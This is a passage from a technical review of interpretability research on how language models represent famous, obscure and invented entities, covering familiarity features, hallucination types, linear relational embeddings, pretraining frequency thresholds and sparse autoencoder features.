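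Leaving out the description also has a drawback, because the description may trigger recall that the bare name does not, as the original context did in Calderon's encoding test. An auditor could separate the two effects by putting an invented name in the same paragraph. If the probe's score is the same for both names, the paragraph probably explains the result. A higher score for the real name would suggest that the weights contribute something, provided the auditor tries several invented names to allow for differences in spelling.

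A probe trained on bare names may also give misleading results when the input contains other text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the classifier scored non-factual answers to questions on that topic as more factual than the factual ones. Its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

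Lampinen and colleagues measured at the words "Yes" and "No", and the reversal was much weaker when the earlier text was clearly a science-fiction story. A factual paragraph about a company may not cause such a reversal, but an auditor would need to test the probe on names described in the prompt before relying on its results for them.

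## How does a model's internal state differ for known and unknown names?

Before a model answers a question about a person or company, its hidden states differ depending on whether the name is known or unknown to it. Researchers can reliably detect this difference between famous and invented names, but there is less evidence on obscure real names. A signal that a name is familiar also doesn't identify the person or company it refers to.

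### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

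They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state at each name's last token. For every feature j, they calculated a separation score:

s(j) = share of known names that activate j − share of unknown names that activate j

For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that work for all four entity types, they picked the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random text.

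The features that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both also seemed to work for other kinds of entity, including companies such as FedEx, but Ferrando and colleagues support this with example sentences, not measured rates.

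They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of the titles in the small Gemma model and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity feature was active for 6% and 13%. The unknown-entity feature may have missed some titles because they are made of common words. The features do more than track how predictable a name's tokens are, since their correlation with token probability was below 0.07 in every model tested.

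To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a feature's direction d to the hidden state h while the model runs:

h_new = h + α · d

They set α to about twice the norm of h (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Steering the chat version of the small Gemma model toward "unknown" made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and a question about a famous basketball player. Steering toward "known" reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and steering Llama toward "known" did not reduce its refusals.

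Steering a name toward "unknown" also reduced later layers' attention to it, including in the parts of those layers that extract attributes. This would interfere with the transfer step in Geva's account of recall.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one group of features leads Claude to decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress that default. According to the website Sify, when Claude was asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The name Michael Jordan activates the features that suppress the default. If the familiar-name features activate when Claude lacks the fact it needs, it may invent an answer.

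The evidence from Claude comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also traces a simplified replacement for the model, so they check its predictions by changing features in the original model.

### Does the model rely on these features?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested Ferrando's two features in the small Gemma model. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, where 0.5 is chance. The known-entity feature reached 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature, for which unknown names should score higher, reached 0.75. Steering raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

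But this steering pushed the unknown-entity feature far above any value it takes on ordinary prompts. When Che and Li set it near the top of its natural range instead, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones, which reproduced 12% of the natural difference in refusals. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The feature detects unfamiliar names reasonably well, but there is little evidence that it affects whether the model answers ordinary prompts.

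They also asked 500 pairs of questions in which one question used an entity's common name and the other used a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity feature's value made no difference. Nearly all the benefit of the common name was therefore present in that hidden state, but almost none of it came from the known-entity feature.

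This is a useful test of rarity because the model had stored the same facts in both cases. It gave fewer correct answers for the rare alias. But an obscure company differs from a famous game with an obscure alias, because the model may have stored little about the company under any name.

Che and Li also tested a direction defined as the average hidden state of known names minus that of unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value along this direction into questions about known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but copying the "known" value into questions about unknown entities removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of the Llama model may compensate for the change. Finding a familiarity signal at one token doesn't show that the model's behavior depends on it there.

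Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, also steered a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, along a similar direction, using questions in Polish about athletes. Steering toward "unfamiliar" on questions about famous names raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" on questions about obscure and invented names lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model then invented fluent biographies. Random directions of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals. Brzezinka applied the change at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that this direction normally determines whether the model refuses.

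Other models don't act on the signal at all. Three models from other families never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, including 400 about invented entities, even though a probe on their hidden states could distinguish real names from invented ones.

### Wrong answers with and without recall

A model can also give a wrong answer about a name that appears often in its training data. It may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. If it answers that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may be defaulting to a common city. Cheang and colleagues call the answer about Obama an associated hallucination and the answer about Johnston an unassociated one.

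To separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

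The threshold is high, since it is the average for correct answers and some of those must fall below it. Many answers labeled unassociated may therefore still depend on the name to some extent, so the label doesn't prove that the model has stored nothing about the person.

The mix of answers changed sharply with popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by monthly Wikipedia page views:

| Answer | Least popular people | Most popular people |
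|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Among wrong answers alone, the associated share rises from about 1% to 29%. Page views are only a proxy for pretraining frequency, but *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports using them. It counted entity mentions in the open pretraining text of the OLMo models and found that these counts correlate strongly with Wikipedia popularity across entity types.

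The name's hidden states had nearly the same norm in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, and attention carried a similar amount of information from the name to the prompt's last token. In unassociated hallucinations, the norm was slightly smaller and attention carried less information.

Cheang and colleagues also found differences in the last token's hidden states, which they compared using cosine similarity (1 for states that point in the same direction, 0 for states at right angles). In early layers, the average similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. The states for different people move further apart when the model retrieves information about each person. When it doesn't, much of their remaining similarity probably comes from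 the wording of the prompt.

Probes detected only unassociated hallucinations well. A probe on the name's hidden state distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for associated hallucinations. Page views alone gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.48, respectively, so for unassociated hallucinations the probe was only slightly better than a measure of the person's popularity.

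Training the model to decline had the same limitation. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned it to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Results for Mistral-7B showed the same overall pattern. All the subjects were people, so applying these findings to companies is an inference.

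### What a 5% smaller norm means

In layers 10 to 15 of LLaMA, the hidden states of names that led to unassociated hallucinations had an average norm about 0.95 times that of names that led to correct answers. This difference is small, and a ratio of averages doesn't show how much individual names vary, so an auditor could not use it to classify a single name.

Part of the difference could come from tokenization. Cheang and colleagues averaged the norm over all the tokens of a name, and rare names tend to split into more tokens. The average for a rare name may therefore include more tokens at which the model hasn't yet read the whole name.

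Norm is also a poor measure of how much information a hidden state contains. Suppose the state for a well-known person combines a part shared by all names with an orthogonal part specific to that person. If the state for an unknown person has only the shared part and its norm is 5% smaller, the missing part is √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 times as long as the well-known person's whole state. A small difference in norm could therefore mean that everything specific to the person is missing. But if the two states point in the same direction and differ only in length, a linear probe's w·h is just 5% smaller for the unknown person, and little may be missing.

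Cheang and colleagues expected rare names to have smaller norms because, they write, entities that appear more often in pretraining tend to have larger ones. For this they cite *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024), which studies how neural networks behave on inputs unlike their training data but does not measure how often names occur in a language model's pretraining text. They take from it the idea that a layer produces a smaller output when its input fits its weights poorly. They found some support for this in the MLPs, where the states for unassociated hallucinations fit the weights less well than those for associated ones.

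Rare names plausibly fit the weights poorly, but this is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues did not plot norm against popularity or the number of mentions in pretraining text. They compared norms across answer types and, separately, how answer types varied with popularity.

### Four meanings of a weak representation

When people call an obscure company's representation weak, they may mean any of several things, such as that it has a small norm. The table lists four of these meanings, with the closest measurement of each.

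| Meaning | For an obscure company | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller norm | The hidden state at its name is shorter | Cheang and colleagues compared norms by type of answer |
| Fewer retrievable attributes | The model can recall few facts from the name | Che and Li compared accuracy for common names and rare aliases |
| Poor separation from similar names | Its hidden state is hard to tell from those of other small companies | None directly; studies compare whole groups, such as famous and invented names |
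| Little causal effect on output | Removing or blocking the name barely changes the answer | Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name |

Ferrando's features indicate whether a name resembles those the model can answer questions about, but don't directly measure any of the above. The steering experiments measure the effect of a general familiarity signal, so they provide little evidence about how strongly one company's own representation affects the output.

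The four kinds of weakness can occur separately. A company's hidden state could have a typical norm but few retrievable attributes, or it could be easy to distinguish by the spelling of the company's name but have little effect on the answer. Separation matters most to an auditor searching for a particular company, because a feature that is active for every familiar name can't identify that company.

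In practice, a model can also recognize a name without being able to recall facts about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on 42 famous Polish athletes and 42 invented ones. A linear probe separated the two groups almost perfectly in all four models. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave fully correct answers for none of the famous athletes under a strict standard and for six under a more lenient one. The largest, with 11 billion, did so for 19 and 33.

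Some evidence suggests that a hidden state can also indicate how much a model knows about an entity. As Brzezinka's paper notes, Gottesman and Geva showed in 2024 that a probe on an entity's hidden states can predict how accurately a model will answer questions about it. The probe does not identify the facts behind those answers.

### Does a model treat an obscure name as a generic one?

If a model has learned nothing about Tavrel Okumsen, it can still infer from the prompt that he is a person and guess his origin from his name. It may then answer as it would for anyone with a similar name. In that case, its hidden state would represent a typical member of a category, and a search of that state would find the category but no information specific to Okumsen.

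Cheang's results give this idea some support. The last-token states stayed more similar for unassociated hallucinations, and the model spread its probability over more possible answers, as we would expect if it were choosing among typical fathers or birth dates. But these measurements come from the end of the prompt, so a name's own hidden state could still be distinctive even if attention passes little of that information to the last token.

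Brzezinka's Bielik study offers a more direct comparison, because it also includes 42 obscure but real athletes. One of its measures is how concentrated the MLP's activity is in a few neurons. With a_i as the activity of neuron i,

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²  and  IPR = Σ p_i²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is higher when activity is concentrated in fewer neurons. If n neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, it equals 1/n. Using the IPR or a related measure at the prompt's last token, Brzezinka could separate famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.97–1.00, but obscure from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.70–0.82. The models therefore processed obscure real athletes much more like invented athletes than like famous ones.

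The lower end of that range may be due to chance, because Brzezinka chose the best result from many layers, and randomly shuffled labels gave scores of up to about 0.70 in a comparison of the same size. A trained probe did better, separating obscure from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.82–0.91. This is evidence against a completely generic representation, but the probe may have relied on the spelling of the invented names.

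Brzezinka's later study used a finer scale of popularity, dividing 1,200 real Polish people and cities into ten groups by page views and adding 240 invented names. In models trained mainly or additionally on Polish text, a familiarity probe's score rose with popularity (average rank correlation 0.28–0.57). In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which have no Polish focus, the correlation was at most 0.11.

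Further training on Polish text also strengthened this relationship. The correlation rose from 0.10 in the base version of Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in a Polish model built from it, and from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons keep the architecture and tokenizer fixed, so they are good evidence that training on relevant text makes familiarity more graded, but they don't vary how often any one person is mentioned.

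The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are harder to interpret because their probes separated real from invented names but barely ranked the real ones by popularity. The models may have recognized famous and obscure Poles about equally well, or the probes may have relied on differences in spelling. A simple classifier that used only letter patterns reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86–0.93 for the probes on the largest model in each family. Spelling could therefore account for much of the separation, but probably not all.

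The best evidence that a model's hidden states contain information specific to many individual names comes from Morand's test, in which a model writes out a full name from the hidden state of the name's last token. This would be impossible if that state encoded only a category. But a state can preserve a name's spelling without containing any facts about the person. None of these experiments tests whether a model can distinguish two equally obscure people by anything other than the spelling of their names.

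## How often must a fact appear before a linear representation forms?

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of the open model OLMo-7B with its pretraining text. Facts of a given type, such as the capitals of countries, reliably had a nearly linear representation once their subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. This matters to an auditor because a linear probe can only read information that the model stores in linear form. But the figure is an average over many entities, and there is little direct evidence about individual rare ones.

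### One map for a whole relation

A relation is a type of fact that links a subject to an object, such as a company to the city of its headquarters. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that for some relations, a single linear map can approximate how a model computes the object from the subject. They call this map a linear relational embedding, or LRE.

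Take the prompt "British Railways Board is headquartered in the city of", which a model should complete with "London". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the company's name in a middle layer. Let o be the final layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The model computes o from s and the rest of the prompt, c, through many nonlinear steps, written together as F(s, c). The LRE replaces all of them with

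F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every company.

To estimate W and b, Hernandez and colleagues take eight companies and put solved examples before each one in the prompt, so that the model gives the right kind of answer. For each company i, they compute the Jacobian J_i, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. For hidden states close to s_i, this gives

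F(s, c) ≈ F(s_i, c) + J_i (s − s_i)

Each company therefore gives one estimate of W, which is J_i, and one of b, which is F(s_i, c) − J_i s_i. The LRE averages these estimates over the eight companies. Eight are enough because each Jacobian is already a complete matrix, with about 16.8 million entries if a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. An ordinary regression on eight examples did worse. The averaged W usually underestimates how much o changes, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations checked, so the LRE multiplies it by a constant, β.

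They then score the map on other companies in two ways.

- *Faithfulness* is the share of companies for which Ws + b gives the same next token as the full model. If the model wrongly answers "Paris", a faithful map gives "Paris" too.
- *Causality* is the share of cases in which the map, run backwards, can change the model's answer. To change "London" to "Tokyo", they take the final state o′ for a company based in Tokyo, add Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the hidden state s, and check whether the model now predicts "Tokyo". In practice they use an approximate inverse that ignores W's weakest directions.

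Across 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half.

### Counting through two trillion tokens

Merullo and colleagues asked why some relations have a good linear map and others don't. They used 24 factual relations from Hernandez's set, with about 10,000 subjects and objects, and searched for these names in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's pretraining text. They counted a subject and its object as co-occurring if both appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. They fitted maps to eight saved versions of each OLMo model, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, and compared each version with the counts from the text it had been trained on so far. For GPT-J they had only the final model and counts for its whole training text, the Pile.

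Causality correlated with the average number of co-occurrences at r = 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly linear if its causality exceeds 0.9. On average, relations passed that level above these counts:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
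| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The point in training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference. If its pairs were common enough to pass the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens, the map was very likely to be good already. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more than the model's general ability at that stage. Larger models may need fewer exposures, but Merullo and colleagues caution against concluding this from three models.

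Linear structure was reliable above the thresholds, but some relations had it at lower counts. The results therefore support only the weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that linear structure forms "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the thresholds. The paper's conclusion claims that frequencies below a threshold will not yield these linear maps, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise summarizes the result as linear maps failing to emerge at low frequency.

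The correlation was also lower in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 relations and found that faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with subject-object co-occurrence, 0.57 with the object's frequency and only 0.14 with the subject's. It measured faithfulness, while Merullo measured causality, so the numbers are not directly comparable. In both studies, though, co-occurrence predicted linearity better than the subject's frequency did. A company that often appears in lists of sponsors, but rarely next to the name of its home city, may therefore lack a linear representation of where it is based.

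These results do not prove that frequency causes linear structure, because Merullo and colleagues could not afford to retrain the models with different frequencies, and relations differ in many ways besides frequency.

### Facts about companies

Three of the relations concern companies. The table combines Hernandez and colleagues' counts of the facts GPT-J got right with the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues measured in OLMo-3-7B.

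| Relation | Facts GPT-J got right | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B | Subjects per distinct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product → company | 366 of 522 | 68% | 17.4 |
| Company → headquarters | 316 of 674 | 54% | 4.1 |
| Company → chief executive | 90 of 298 | 5% | 1.0 |

Merullo and colleagues found the same order for the two relations that start from a company. The headquarters relation scored below the relations for countries' largest cities and currencies, and the chief executive relation scored lower still.

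The low score on chief executives may have a cause other than rarity. Companies often share a headquarters city, but almost every company has its own chief executive, so the map has to pick the right name from hundreds. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation in GPT-J, even though they tested only companies whose chief executive the model could name. They suggest that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. The mother and father relations, whose answers are also nearly unique to each person, scored 7% in OLMo-3-7B. A linear search for a company's chief executive might therefore fail even when the company is famous.

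### Correct answers without a linear map

OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, although a star and its constellation appeared together only 21 times on average in the training text. The relation's causality was only 44%, so a model can evidently answer correctly about rare pairs without the near-linear structure that Merullo and colleagues looked for.

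Star names complicate the results, however. One star in the set has the catalog name "rho01 Cnc", and Cnc is astronomers' abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model could work out the answer without having read about the star. A search for the catalog name also misses articles that call the star 55 Cancri, so the average of 21 is probably too low. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B associated "rho01 Cnc" with "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. Confusing names, rather than rarity, could therefore explain some of the low causality.

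For most relations, accuracy and causality were close. In the final OLMo-7B, they differed by 11 percentage points on average. The only other relation whose accuracy far exceeded its causality was product → company, which also had low counts. Linear structure sometimes formed before the model became accurate. At one point in training, the map from foods to their countries had a causality of 65% while the model's accuracy was 42%.

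Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, separated recall from linear structure in 70 relations and 11 models. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the subject's hidden state. They then replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for every place in Europe and "zebra" for every place in Asia, and fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places. This tested whether a model that learns that Paris is "crab" will also choose "crab" for Munich.

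The probe's accuracy before fine-tuning correlated with success on the new subjects at 0.87–0.92, while the model's recall of the original answers correlated at only 0.63–0.74. Controlling for how often the subjects appear in pretraining text barely changed the probe's correlation. So linear structure affects later learning in a way that recall or subject frequency alone can't predict. But Mehri and Schütze averaged frequency over each relation and did not count co-occurrences, so they did not test Merullo's explanation directly.

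A low LRE score can also reflect the method used to measure linearity. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian approximation crude and test for linearity with a different type of probe. They found that linearity varies across models and layers and can depend on the wording of the relation in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods.

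### What an average of 1,000 hides

Suppose a relation contains 100 companies. One appears with its headquarters city 100,000 times, and the other 99 appear with theirs ten times each. The average is 1,010, just above OLMo-7B's threshold, although 99 of the companies are obscure. Merullo's result therefore doesn't show that a company with ten co-occurrences has no linear representation, or that a company with 2,000 must have one.

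A good score on such a lopsided relation would even be evidence that the map works for rare companies, because causality could exceed 0.9 only if the edits succeeded for most of the 99. Real counts are often lopsided, so some of Merullo's high scores may well include many subjects whose counts are far below the average. But the published results give one score for each relation and don't break it down by each subject's count.

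Merullo's thresholds are based on causality. A causality test overwrites the answer, which could work even if the company's hidden state contained little about its headquarters. A search has to read what is already in the hidden state, and faithfulness is closer to measuring that. Hernandez and colleagues found that causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, so reliable reading may require more occurrences than Merullo's thresholds.

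A map fitted on famous companies might work on an obscure one, because the map is the same for all subjects and needs only the obscure company's hidden state to encode the city in roughly the same directions. Merullo and colleagues also found that maps fitted on facts the model got wrong worked about as well as maps fitted on facts it got right, so a useful map doesn't seem to require examples the model gets right. But an auditor would fit the map on famous companies and apply it to an obscure one, and nobody has tested that properly.

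In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both extract the subject's country, whatever the subject is. If such a map works on an obscure company, that may show only that the model has associated the company with a country, perhaps from the spelling of its name.

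### Evidence on individual entities

The closest thing to a test on rarer entities is a small experiment on countries by Rohweder and colleagues. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly. Nine came from Hernandez's dataset, and the 13 they added appear less often in text. The linear map recovered the capital for 7 of the 9 and 5 of the 13. It recovered the largest city equally often in each group.

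The map's wrong answers were mostly better-known associations. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, Geneva for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam. The model answered every question correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors. Rohweder and colleagues consider the result consistent with linear structure weakening for rarer entities.

This is weak evidence, because a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the map were equally likely to succeed in both groups. The paper also doesn't report how often each country appears, and Switzerland and Vietnam are both well known. If the map already fails for well-known countries, it may do much worse on a little-known company, but that is an extrapolation over a very wide range of frequencies.

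Rohweder and colleagues also tested how much linearity depends on what the model associates with a name alone. They gave the model the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with the subject's name and with no mention of the relation, and used Jacobians to compute which words its hidden state made more likely. Across the 28 relations, the rank of the model's eventual answer among these words correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation therefore tends to be linear when its answers are among the words the model most strongly associates with its subjects.

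The same measure was much less useful for individual facts. Within a relation, its median correlation with how highly the LRE ranked the answer was only 0.24. One reason is that obscure names were confused with better-known ones that share a surname. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because the law firm Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. In such cases, a linear readout may describe the wrong entity, which is worse for an auditor than an empty result.

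A linear map may also produce an answer about a subject the model knows nothing about. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects in 15 relations. The more linear the relation was for real subjects, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining (r between 0.58 and 0.84). A model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States and the invented star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius. Lu and colleagues suggest that the shared linear structure makes it easy to produce a plausible object for any subject, known or not.

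The fitted maps were not applied to the invented names, so this mechanism is unconfirmed. But the possibility gives an auditor another reason to compare a real company's result with the results for several invented ones.

### Estimating frequency from the model

If linearity rises with frequency, researchers should be able to use it to estimate how often a name appeared in training text that the developer keeps private. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest to make such estimates by averaging the predictions of 100 decision trees. Its inputs included the faithfulness and causality scores, the probability the language model gave to the correct answer, and the language model's accuracy. They tested the random forest on relations excluded from its training data and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

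For the frequency of objects in OLMo-7B's training text, about 70% of the predictions were correct, about 30 percentage points more than without the linear scores. The linear scores also reduced the typical error from a factor of about 67 to about 8 (average errors of 4.2 and 2.1 in natural logarithms). For subject–object co-occurrences, they reduced it only from a factor of 10 to about 7.

Merullo and colleagues then trained the forest on one model and applied it to another, as someone studying a model whose training data is private would have to do. The table shows the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true value.

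| Predicted count | Model tested | Linear scores | Output probabilities | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject–object pair | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject–object pair | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method is most useful for objects, which are often common names such as countries. For pairs, it did barely better on OLMo-7B than guessing the average. An auditor also can't use a prediction within a factor of ten to determine whether a company's founder appears beside its name ten times or 90 times.

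Individual predictions can also be far off. For Princess Diana, who had 27,094 mentions, the forest predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, it predicted 974,550 instead of 2,817. It came closer for Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, predicting 59 mentions when the true count was 48. An auditor could get a rough idea of frequency by averaging over many facts, but shouldn't rely on an estimate from a single one.

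### Changing the frequencies

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with different entity frequencies, which Merullo could not do. They measured the models' answers, not their linear representations. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, France or Brazil?" A model might choose the country mentioned more often in the training text, the one in a particular position in the question, or the one that is actually larger.

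At each stage of training, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's choices from these three factors. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. In small models with 163 million parameters, frequency mattered most at first, then position, and finally the countries' true areas. The models reached this final phase only if at least 0.1% of their training text was worked comparisons.

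To test whether uneven frequency caused the models' early preference for frequent countries, Chan and colleagues selected training text in which all countries appeared about equally often. In ordinary text, the most common country had 165,998 mentions and the least common had 26. With the balanced text, the preference was much weaker. It nearly disappeared when the worked comparisons were also balanced, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the preference, although selecting different text also changes its topics. When the models judged which of two people was born later, balancing the worked comparisons weakened the preference more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions most of the people so rarely.

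OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, went through the same phases in the same order. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the model had to choose the smaller or earlier of two entities, and the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion-parameter model began to do so after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

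The small models trained on ordinary text preferred frequent entities less as training went on, but late in training they were still more accurate when the correct country was the more common one. If larger models keep some of this preference, an auditor who asks a model to choose between two companies could mistake the preference for loyalty to the better-known one, or miss a weak loyalty to the other. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the models' hidden states represent how often an entity appeared.

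## Do sparse autoencoders find features for rare entities?

Sparse autoencoders often find a separate feature for a famous person or a large city, but rarely for a little-known one. In the most detailed measurement, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept needed to appear about once in every 12 million tokens to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature. Many companies that a model can answer questions about probably appear less often than that, so an auditor who finds no feature for such a company can't conclude that the model has no representation of it.

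### Why training favors common concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, write the state that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds from a hidden state x as

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how strongly x activates that feature, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the average, over all tokens in the autoencoder's training text, of

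L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on activations, weighted by λ. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction very long.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, a feature that helps on many tokens reduces it more than one that helps on few. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze a simplified case in which every concept is either present or absent and one feature is enough to represent it. Each token where a concept appears adds 1 to the loss if the concept has no feature, but only λ if it has one. A feature for a concept that appears on a share p of tokens therefore reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ), and the best dictionary with N features covers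 the N most common concepts. In this case, a feature for a name that appears once per million tokens reduces the loss 100 times as much as a feature for a name that appears once per 100 million.

Rare features also take longer to learn, even when the dictionary has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Plain gradient descent would therefore take about 100 times as long to correct the same error for the rarer of those two names. Adam, the optimizer used to train many sparse autoencoders, reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

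### Which concepts had a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on hidden states from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | One over the number of live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | once per 1 million tokens |
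| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

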